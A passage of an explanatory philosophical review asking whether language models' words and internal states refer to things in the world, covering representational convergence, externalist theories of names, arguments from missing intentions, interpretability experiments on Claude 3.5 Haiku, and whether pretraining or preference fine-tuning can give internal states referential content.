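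To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for instance, each picture was compared with the wrong caption. They recalculated the best score for many such shuffles and counted only the amount by which the real pairing exceeded them. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still agreed on neighbours, meaning which items are closest to which, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Chance affects agreement on neighbours much less. If each of 1,001 items has 10 neighbours, two unrelated models will agree on about 1% of them, however long their vectors are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on shared neighbourhoods.

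*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself make the overall convergence disappear, and conclude that the question remains open. The answer affects what a learner could work out, because knowing only that horses are near donkeys and cows leaves more possible ways to match words with pictures than knowing how near they are.

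*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, by Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp, accepts that text, pictures, sounds and recordings of brain activity share a structure, but rejects the Platonic interpretation of it. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as the words for serpents and monsters, and so do pictures of dragons, even though there are no dragons for any of them to refer to. Ramidi and Scharp also worry that the methods used to produce vectors might impose some of the similarity, much as zipping a text file and a photograph gives two files of the same format.

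The dragon example also shows that a word can have many stable relations to other words, and even to pictures, without referring to anything that exists. So these relations can't be what makes a word refer, though they may help determine what it would refer to if such a thing existed.

### What text leaves out

If people rarely mention something, a learner can't recover it from their words. Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of words with people's and found the least agreement about bodily action, which suggests that this is one of the things text leaves out.

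The researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. With four models and seven qualities that aren't directly about the senses, they made 28 comparisons. In 16 of these, they found no sign that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. This was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for bodily action, and all six involved GPT-4, which had also been trained on images.

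Xu and colleagues also checked how the ratings grouped words. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people consider pasta more like noodles than roses because of how it looks and tastes as well. Here too, the models were closest to people on ratings unrelated to particular senses. The models date from around 2023, and newer ones may do better. But people seldom write down what their bodies are doing while they smell a flower, so text alone is unlikely to close the gap completely.

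### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth learn about colour mainly from other people's words. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 such adults in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). The tasks included ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The participants largely agreed with sighted people about everything except colour.

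This is the opposite of what you would expect if blind people simply remembered what others had told them, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words, and "elephants are grey" is an easy sentence to remember. Kim and colleagues found a better explanation in the blind participants' mistakes, which suggested that they inferred what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they tended to give bats the skin texture of mammals but the shape of birds.

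Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that patterns in language could explain some of this knowledge too, because similarities in how animal names are used in text partly match people's judgements about how the animals look. The two explanations are compatible, since people have to learn which kind an animal belongs to before they can infer anything from its kind, and patterns in how others talk could help them learn this.

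In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of objects. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas would probably be the same colour, and so would two stop signs, whose colour has a purpose, whereas two cars might well differ. They also explained why in similar ways. The blind adults had apparently learned more from conversation about how colour works than about the colours of particular objects.

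Language can teach people a great deal about things they have never perceived. But, as Harnad argues, blind people who learn this way can build on what they have touched and heard, which a text-only model can't do.

The comparison also casts doubt on one of Bender and Koller's standards. They say that the octopus couldn't pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects. A person blind from birth couldn't pick out the red mug from a row of mugs by looking, yet if they ask for the red mug, they are talking about red. So a speaker's inability to pick out what a word refers to doesn't show that the word refers to nothing. It could still matter that the blind person, unlike the octopus, can pick out the mugs.

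### How much a few fixed points add

The relation between structure and reference is easiest to see when a learner already knows what a few words refer to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Aho and colleagues that modelled how children might learn words in this way. They gave a program a few words with their matching pictures, then two new words and two new pictures. The program had to match the new words to the new pictures by comparing how each related to the ones it had already been given. Guessing would be right half the time. With about 21 known words, the program was right about 80% of the time, and with 83, about 90%. It did better when it learned the words in roughly the order that children do than in a random order.

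Other experiments that Ramidi and Scharp describe suggest that a bigger vocabulary also helps, because each word's pattern of similarities becomes more distinctive with more words to compare it to. "Cat" and "dog" are easy to confuse when the only other word is "aeroplane", but much less so when there are also words for barking, mice and leads. A real language has tens of thousands of words, so it may leave few symmetries for a learner to get wrong, provided something has already determined which relations in the world the patterns in the text correspond to.

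Text alone can't settle the correspondence, because any sentence describing it is more text, and the shift that moves Nora, the horse and the cow also moves the words in that sentence. Aho and colleagues supplied the first pairs in their experiment. Blind people get theirs from touch, hearing and the people around them. A text-only model receives no pairs, although the people who wrote its training text had many. Its words can therefore be connected to things only if they keep the connection their writers gave them or if training builds a new one.

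## Whether a system can refer by joining a community's use of words

Most people who talk about Socrates know little about him, and none has met him. They learned his name from other people who already used it to talk about him. A text-only model also gets its words from people who used them to talk about things. If that is enough for reference, the model's words could refer to trams and cities.

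Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on history and community, not only on what its user knows. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the American philosopher Saul Kripke described how this could work for names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on to people who have never met him. Someone far along such a chain may know only that Feynman is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, but the speaker still refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him.

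### Peano, water and elms

Mandelkern and Linzen use the example of a logic student, Luke, to show that a speaker can refer to someone he knows very little about. Suppose that all Luke has ever read about Peano is one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and that Luke repeats this claim in a text message. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, who did prove it, and the message would be true. But the message is false, so Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is mistaken.

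Luke might also believe that people called Peano "Peano" during his lifetime, but Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this belief isn't what connects him with the right man. They suppose that both mathematicians went by the name "Georg Kreisel" while they were alive and got their present names later. Luke's belief would then be false, but he would still be talking about Peano. His belief that "Peano" refers to Peano would be true, but it can't determine the reference, because it would be true whoever the name referred to.

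Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had used it for. Under Russell's definition, the word would instead mean both liquids, because they have the same effects on people.

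In another of Putnam's examples, a speaker can't tell elms from beeches and believes the same things about both. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her "beech" refers to beeches. Putnam explained this partly by deference, meaning that she uses the word for whatever experts on trees use it for.

These cases count against Russell's view that a speaker's own associations give a word like "Peano" its meaning. They are consistent with his claim that a belief gets its reference from the meanings of its parts, since Luke's belief is about Peano because his word "Peano" means Peano.

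### Text with a history

Suppose a model's training text includes the sentence that Luke read, and the model later outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its word may refer to Peano just as Luke's does:

1. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
2. He didn't need to meet Peano, recognise him or have true beliefs about him.
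3. The words in the training text have the same history of use.
4. So if the model belongs to that community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

On this view, the words in the training data have a history of use, which a learner doesn't have to be able to detect. Luke refers with the name even though he is wrong about its history, since he thinks it goes back to whoever proved the theorem. Putnam's argument from shifted assignments therefore doesn't refute this view. It shows that the arrangement of words doesn't fix what they refer to, but Mandelkern and Linzen say that their history does. Bender and Koller's octopus might send a word that refers to coconuts even if it can't work out what "coconut" refers to.

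Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim their argument is decisive, because the fourth step depends on whether a model belongs to the community. They think models appear to belong, since models converse in fairly ordinary ways. They ask only whether the model's words refer to Peano, and leave aside whether the model itself does.

One argument that models can't refer is that they may lack the right intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the strong requirement that a speaker must intend a word to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker, more plausible requirement is that the speaker must intend to use the word as her community does. This intention can't be an explicit thought about reference, or small children would fail the requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention implicitly.

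They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brain activity into replies. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably accept that he is talking about Peano, which is good evidence that being cut off from the world doesn't prevent reference. However, Izzy presumably wants to get out and means what he writes, so the example doesn't show that something without intentions could refer.

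Chains of use also explain what some words refer to better than others. Baggio and Murphy object that externalism covers only a narrow class of expressions, and that "I" and "here" are problem cases. Unlike "Peano", which refers to the same man whoever uses it, "here" refers to wherever the speaker is, so earlier uses of the word don't determine which place it refers to.

### Names that nobody has used before

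In *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch argues more confidently than Mandelkern and Linzen that the names a model outputs inherit their reference through Kripke's causal chains. He extends this to words for natural and social kinds. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), considers this strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an approach based on J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch has since defended the causal approach.

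*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the chains but finds them incomplete. A chain may connect the name "Paris" with a city, but it doesn't explain how a model produces sentences that suit Paris in France on one occasion and Paris in Texas on another. Each city is at the start of a chain, so something about the particular use has to determine which city the name refers to.

A model can also use names that have no chain of earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its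 reference from the training text.

A model's words might refer because of what its builders intended. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and its reading still refers to that temperature because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly argues that a model's names are not connected to human chains of use, but that its designers' intentions can still make its outputs true or false. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.

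The user's intentions might better explain the reference, because the user asked for a name that would refer to someone. But Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would refer to Robespierre even if a program had put the prompt together at random. They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre, which on some theories of mind would be evidence that it has intentions. A simpler explanation may be that the new name refers to Robespierre through the facts the model attached to it, since those facts came from people writing about him. This would require that reference can be passed on through facts as well as names.

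### Training in place of naming

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that existing externalist theories of reference are too specific to humans. In Kripke's account, for example, someone first names a thing, perhaps while pointing at it, and each later speaker intends to use the name as the previous one did. A computer program does neither. Cappelen and Dever propose a version of externalism that keeps the general pattern, in which connections outside the speaker determine what a word refers to, and drops the human details.

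Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which classifies a loan applicant called Lucie as high risk. Looking inside the network for what makes its output mean "high risk" would be like examining the threads of a banknote to find out why it is valuable. They look instead at the program's training, in which people labelled millions of old cases "high risk" or "low risk" and the program adjusted itself until its outputs matched the labels. They suggest that this training plays the role of naming, and that the output means high risk because people used that property to train the program.

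Mistakes in the labels raise the disjunction problem again. Suppose that Pat, who prepared the cases, wrongly labelled three reliable borrowers as high risk. SmartCredit's output might then mean *high risk*, which is what Pat intended, or *high risk or one of those three people*, which is what the labelled cases have in common. Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content that gives the program's users the most knowledge. They accept that the answer can depend on what the bank plans to do with the output. This is reasonable for a credit score, but meaning that depends partly on the program's users is closer to derived meaning.

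They also discuss a context-sensitive program, an app called Lockdown that reports "safe" to Albert in Oslo and "unsafe" to Beth in Stockholm. Each output is about the user's own city. They say something has to determine which place counts as "here", and they suspect that many such questions have no answer until people settle on one through use.

The proposal fits SmartCredit better than it fits a language model. Nobody labels the trams in a language model's training text, so no obvious event first attaches the model's word "tram" to trams. For names, Cappelen and Dever instead suggest that a system can refer to whatever was the main source of the information it received. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre, since most of the information attached to that name came from him.

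### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that Luke can refer to Peano, but they deny that a model can. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it has intentions of a certain kind.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

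The argument for the first premise begins with words that have two meanings. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. If the most natural interpretation decided what she said, she would have said something true. But most people would say that she was wrong, because she meant the animal.

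Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" is probably Maya, wearing her own glasses. But if you know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, you will probably take "she" to be Sita. Maya could even be wearing Sita's glasses. The words fit all of these readings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that only the speaker's intention determines which is correct.

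Their third example is "Malik is quite tall", which Sita says about a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age, who average between 102 and 109 cm, but not if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't secure a particular meaning just by outputting words that seem unambiguous, because any string of letters could mean endlessly many things in some possible language. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the back of a car. On their view, even an ordinary word has a particular meaning only if its user intends to follow a particular set of conventions. The intention needn't be a conscious thought, and can consist in the way that Sita's concepts lead to what she says.

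Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can find chatbots useful even if nothing they output means anything, because readers supply a meaning themselves, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call *ersatz* meaning. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the program outputs a sentence about bats, the reader treats it as if a competent speaker had written it. The reader assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, because a remark about cricket bats would be irrelevant and obviously false. In their view, this interpretation isn't correct, because the output has no meaning to get right, but it is the interpretation most likely to teach the reader something.

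The explanation plausibly accounts for the words' usefulness, since people also learn from things that mean nothing in this sense, such as tree rings. But it has the odd consequence that someone who took the sentence to be about cricket bats would have made a bad choice without misunderstanding it. Also, readers learn a great deal about mammals by interpreting a chatbot's output as English, but would learn nothing about them by interpreting ants' trails that way. The difference comes from the human writing that shaped the model, and an externalist would say that this history also gives the words their meaning.

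### Photocopies and aardvarks

The examples about Sita are convincing, but they show only that intentions help to choose between meanings that words already have. It is harder to show that words have no meaning unless their producer has intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept an exception. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the photocopier intends nothing, because Carson had intentions and the machine preserved the meaning of her text. The dispute is then about whether a language model also preserves the meanings of the text it learned from.

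Lederman and Mahowald argue that a system can refer in this way even when it produces new sentences. They describe a simple program that replaces any name in a sentence with another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from one text and the rest from another, but the program reliably preserves the original sentence's grammar. Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, since grammatical sentences can be nonsense. Modern models, though, reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible output, and would presumably output gibberish if trained on gibberish.

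Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model is sensitive only to the statistics of the text. They argue that if people had always used the same sentences but meant something completely different by them, the model would have learned the same parameters and produced the same outputs, and they conclude that it isn't sensitive to intelligibility. But this reply would also apply to the photocopier, which would have produced the same copy of *Silent Spring* whatever the words meant. An externalist can accept that the outputs would be the same and say that they would have meant something else, just as the same word refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

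Kripke's account of names is harder for externalists to use as support. He held that someone who picks up a name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, his use of it would no longer refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this to show that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to.

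Kripke's example supports a weaker claim than the one he made. It shows that a decision to use the name for something new can break the chain, but not that the chain also breaks when nobody decides anything. The photocopied "Shakespeare" suggests that it doesn't. If you tell a chatbot that you have an aardvark called Napoleon and ask for a bedtime story about him, the name in the story refers to your aardvark, and you are the one who gave it that use. In a history essay, the same chatbot's "Napoleon" would refer to the emperor.

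Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that human language gets its meaning both from what speakers believe and intend and from the language they are using, while a model's outputs get theirs only from the language. This would explain why Sita's intention matters when she says "bat", and why a model's word can still mean something without an intention behind it. It doesn't explain which of the two meanings a model's "bat" has when the language allows both.

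### One vector for "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in the model could determine this choice. They say a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport, so even if its vectors served as intentions, they couldn't determine which kind of bat the word referred to. They raise a similar objection to Cappelen and Dever about the name "Muhammad". Millions of people have this name, but the model has one vector for it, whose main source might be a famous boxer. The model would then refer to the boxer even in a reply to a different Muhammad about his credit score.

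The claim about vectors is true only of the input. In later layers, "bat" gets different vectors in different contexts, just as "bank" does. Researchers had shown this several years earlier with BERT, a model from 2018. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) found that BERT's vectors for the two kinds of bat were reliably further apart than its vectors for related senses, such as chicken the animal and chicken the meat. The more closely related people judged two senses to be, the closer their vectors generally were.

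Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested three text-generating models with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as one about a cat chasing a mouse and one about the batteries in a wireless mouse. In the largest model, the typical distance between the two vectors for the same word rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

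To test whether these differences affected the models' predictions, Scott and colleagues replaced the vector for a word in one sentence with the vector for the same word in the other. They then compared the ten most likely next tokens with those for the sentence the new vector came from. When they swapped vectors in the late layers, about 95% of the tokens matched, but this is almost bound to happen because the model has little left to compute by then. The results from the middle layers are more informative. Between 56% and 79% matched there, compared with 23% to 41% in the early layers.

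Some of the difference comes from things other than meaning. These models compute a word's vector only from that word and the words before it. One of the test sentences begins "The bank of the river", so the vector for "bank" can't reflect the word "river", and any difference in that vector must come from something else, such as the word's position. In one of the models, Scott and colleagues also measured the distances for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle and late layers, these distances were about two-fifths as large as those for words with two unrelated meanings. Position and word order therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the sentences with ambiguous words also differ in their other words, which may explain some of the rest. Nair and colleagues' result helps here because they compared the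 distances with people's judgements about the senses themselves.

These experiments refute the claim that a model cannot distinguish the two kinds of bat. They also suggest how an externalist could handle ambiguity without appealing to intentions. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals, its word "bat" comes from internal states shaped mainly by training on text about animals, so most of the word's history leads back to people who meant the animal. Similarly, a program that reports Muhammad's credit score uses his records, which the boxer played no part in producing.

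Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right about some outputs. If a model produces "A bat is stuck in the window" with no preceding text, there may be no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. But they accept that a user's prompt can sometimes settle such questions, for example by making clear whom "Malik is tall" compares Malik with. Most outputs follow a prompt, so the examples support the conclusion that some outputs lack a definite meaning much better than the conclusion that all do.

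### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model answer the question of how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near there, and these beliefs lead to her answer. They argue that a model has no memories of either place and has only stored how likely various tokens are to occur together.

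This is partly a claim about what happens inside a model, and researchers have begun to check such claims. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

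A model's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a second network that imitates the first but uses parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. Some features responded to text about Dallas, some to text about Texas, and others made the model more likely to name a capital. The researchers traced how the features affected one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with the features for capitals, to Austin. They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

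They then tested this on the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

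The last result is the strongest evidence. Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, yet changing the model's internal state corresponding to Texas changes the answer as you would expect if the model were using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. This would be hard to explain if the model had only a record of which words tend to follow one another. Sita's answer about the F train also combines two facts she learned separately, so the model differs from her less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest.

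The evidence comes from one model and one example that worked well. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the second network copies the first imperfectly.

Their work on rhymes bears more directly on intention. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began that line, and suppressing them made it less likely to end the line with that word. This looks like a plan to use a certain word, though the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. But a person could plan to use "rabbit" for its sound without knowing what it means, so planning to use the word isn't the same as intending to refer to rabbits.

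The way programs pick tokens makes the comparison with intention even harder. Sita could phrase her answer in several ways, but they would all describe the same route. A program usually picks each token partly at random, and the options can contradict one another. If the network gave "Austin" a probability of 95% and "Houston" 2%, the program would occasionally output "Houston", although nothing in the network had changed. Calling this a slip of the tongue assumes that there is something the model meant to say.

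Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition of an implicit intention, however, doesn't require much. Sita implicitly intends to communicate that there is an animal in the window if her thought that there is one explains why she says so. In the California experiment, an internal state explains the model's output in roughly this way. If that state is a thought about Texas, the model comes close to meeting their definition. They would deny that the state is a thought about Texas, because they think a model's states carry information only about tokens. Suppressing and swapping features can't show whether they are right, because a state that represented Texas could have the same effects on the answer as one that represented only the ways people write about Texas.

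## Whether training gives a model's internal states reference

Swapping features in Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't show whether its Texas features represent Texas or only the ways people write about Texas. The word "Texas" in the model's output may refer to Texas because people have long used it that way. But nobody has used the model's internal states to talk about anything, so if those states refer to Texas, it must be for some other reason.

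Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They ask how a vector could refer to something in the world, independently of how people interpret it, when the model only does arithmetic on its numbers. They think a solution for internal states would also cover outputs, because if a state refers to Texas and helps cause the model to output the word "Texas", the word gets its meaning from that state rather than from its readers.

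### Five notions of grounding

Part of the difficulty is that people use "grounding" for at least five different relations:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it represents, such as the word "Texas" with Texas.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" with the sound of a kicked ball.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words or concepts, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male".
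- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a shared understanding, for instance by asking whether "Paris" means the one in France or the one in Texas.
- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, looked up symptoms in a set of rules about blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers the question. They object to Harnad that a link to a sensory state only connects one representation with another, and this objection applies to the other kinds of grounding too. Two speakers can agree on what they mean by "Paris" only if each can already mean something by it, and the rules in a database need a meaning as much as the words used to retrieve them. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences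 they allow.

### The two conditions

In the version of their paper published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics:

1. The state stands in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world.
2. It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

The system also has to use the information. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges. Evolution favoured them because they did so, and later stages of vision use their signals. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, three discs with wedges cut out make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. The cells misrepresent when they signal these edges, because their function is to detect real ones.

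Training can satisfy the second condition only if learning can give a state its function, as Dretske held it can. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relies on Nicholas Shea's more recent version of this idea.

### The link through human writers

The Texas state meets the first condition only indirectly. People knew that Dallas is in Texas and wrote about the two together, and training shaped the model to fit what they wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière think an indirect link is enough, just as people who have never been near enriched uranium can still think about it. In a 2026 blog post, they accept that a model differs substantially from biological organisms because it depends entirely on such links.

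Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty here, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that a coconut was near the writer. This matters a lot for "a tram is coming", which is about a particular place and time, but less for "Dallas is in Texas", which is still true when someone writes it in Ohio.

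### What next-token training selects for

Whether the Texas state meets the second condition depends on why training kept it. Suppose the training text includes a sentence about someone driving from Dallas to the state capital, Austin. Parameters that produce the Texas state when the model processes "Dallas" help it predict "Austin". They also help with many other sentences about Texan senators and football teams, so training strengthens them.

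*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats training as selection and applies the idea to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Training keeps or discards such a feature according to the predictions it leads to. This gives the feature a function, but perhaps only that of predicting text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can have a function beyond this immediate one. There are far more ways to write about facts than there are facts, so a model with limited capacity does better by tracking the facts than by memorising the sentences. If the internal Texas state improved predictions *by* tracking which cities are in Texas, then tracking this could also be its function.

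Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a network whose internal states reveal the positions of the pieces in a game of Othello. When researchers changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in those states, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states have the function of tracking the board. They offer this argument tentatively and expect next-token training to produce such functions only in limited domains.

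Othello is an unusually favourable case because a complete list of moves determines where every piece is, whereas writing about the world can be false. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks next-token training supports the second description of the task, because it never penalises a likely continuation for being false.

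A pretrained model differs from the frog on the same test. Frogs that snapped at things they couldn't eat would have starved, even if those things looked like flies. But if Texas moved its government to Houston and everyone kept writing "Austin", next-token training would still strengthen the states that lead to "Austin". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together.

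People write "Austin" because it *is* the capital, so that fact helps explain why the model's internal state persists. But the text helps explain it too. This is the distality problem again, since the fact and the text are both steps in the causal chain leading to the state, and a defender of the theory needs a reason to pick the fact over the text.

### What raters add

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their example uses a method called direct preference optimisation. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a judge who has to pick the more accurate of two replies prefers "Austin" to "Houston". Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity smaller:

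−log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the reply the judge preferred and y⁻ is the other reply. P is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The number β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as "Austin" becomes more likely than it was and "Houston" less likely.

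Facts about Texas affect training only through the choice of which reply counts as y⁺. The judge chose "Austin" because Austin is the capital, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training on such choices favours internal states that carry the information needed for true answers. This would give the model's internal state for Texas the function of tracking Texas. If that state then became active in response to a question about Oakland, it would misrepresent Oakland as being in Texas. As with the beavers' warnings, the state can have this function even if the model is wrong most of the time.

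Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that training is token prediction from start to finish, with people sometimes deciding which completion is "correct". This is a fair description of fine-tuning on sample answers, but it fits preference training less well. Preference training can make a likely reply less probable just because a judge thought it was false.

A more serious problem is that the judges could be wrong. If they believed that Houston was the capital of Texas, they would reward "Houston", and training would strengthen whatever internal states led to that answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world.

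But teachers can be wrong too. When Nora learned the word "horse", her reward also depended on her teacher's opinion, yet nobody concludes that her word means *whatever my teacher takes for a horse*. When a judge looks up the answer, the reward depends on the facts, much as it does with a good teacher. Nora could also see the horse for herself. If that is what makes the difference, the problem is the model's lack of perception rather than its having judges.

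It is also unclear whether fine-tuning selected the Texas state. Next-token training had probably produced it already, and it might have survived just as well if the judges had rewarded only politeness. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a related objection, that it would be odd if a fairly minor stage of training made the difference between meaning and no meaning. They reply that fine-tuning introduces a new standard of success, even if it adds little to the model's abilities. This is a good answer to the objection that the stage is minor, but the new standard gives the Texas state a function only if it helps explain why that state persisted.

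Their view also implies that the internal states of two identical models can differ in what they refer to. They imagine one model that goes through both stages of training and another that goes through only the first but, by coincidence, ends up with the same parameters. States that owe their reference to fine-tuning in the first model would lack it in the second. If a third model got the same parameters by chance, without any training, its states would refer to nothing, like Swampman's. If this is right, we can't settle what a model's internal states refer to by examining them, although we can learn what they do.

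### What checked results add

Some training replaces the judge's opinion with a test. A developer can run the code a model writes and reward the model if the program gives the right output. States that track a variable's value then persist because the program worked, whatever anyone thinks of the code. People still choose the tests, but that is no more of an obstacle to reference than it was in Steels's language games.

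This is a stronger reason to think the model represents what happens in programs than to think it represents Texas. An automatic check on state capitals would compare the answer with a list that someone wrote, so the list would be in the same position as the judge. A robot that had to reach the capital would be different, because its success would depend on where it ended up. The same model may therefore have some states that refer to program variables and others that track only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all, since its training differs so much from a human life.

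Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions may well imply that such controllers represent things. This is less absurd than it sounds, because they don't claim that a system understands what its states represent, just as the cells that detect edges don't understand edges.

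### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu argued in May 2026 that the problem remains unsolved. A frog whose signal misfires goes hungry, so the animal that has the signal also suffers from its mistakes. In a chatbot's training, these roles belong to different systems. The judges are connected with the world, while the model receives only a number rating its text. Cojocariu says the model's training "borrows its world-connection" from the judges.

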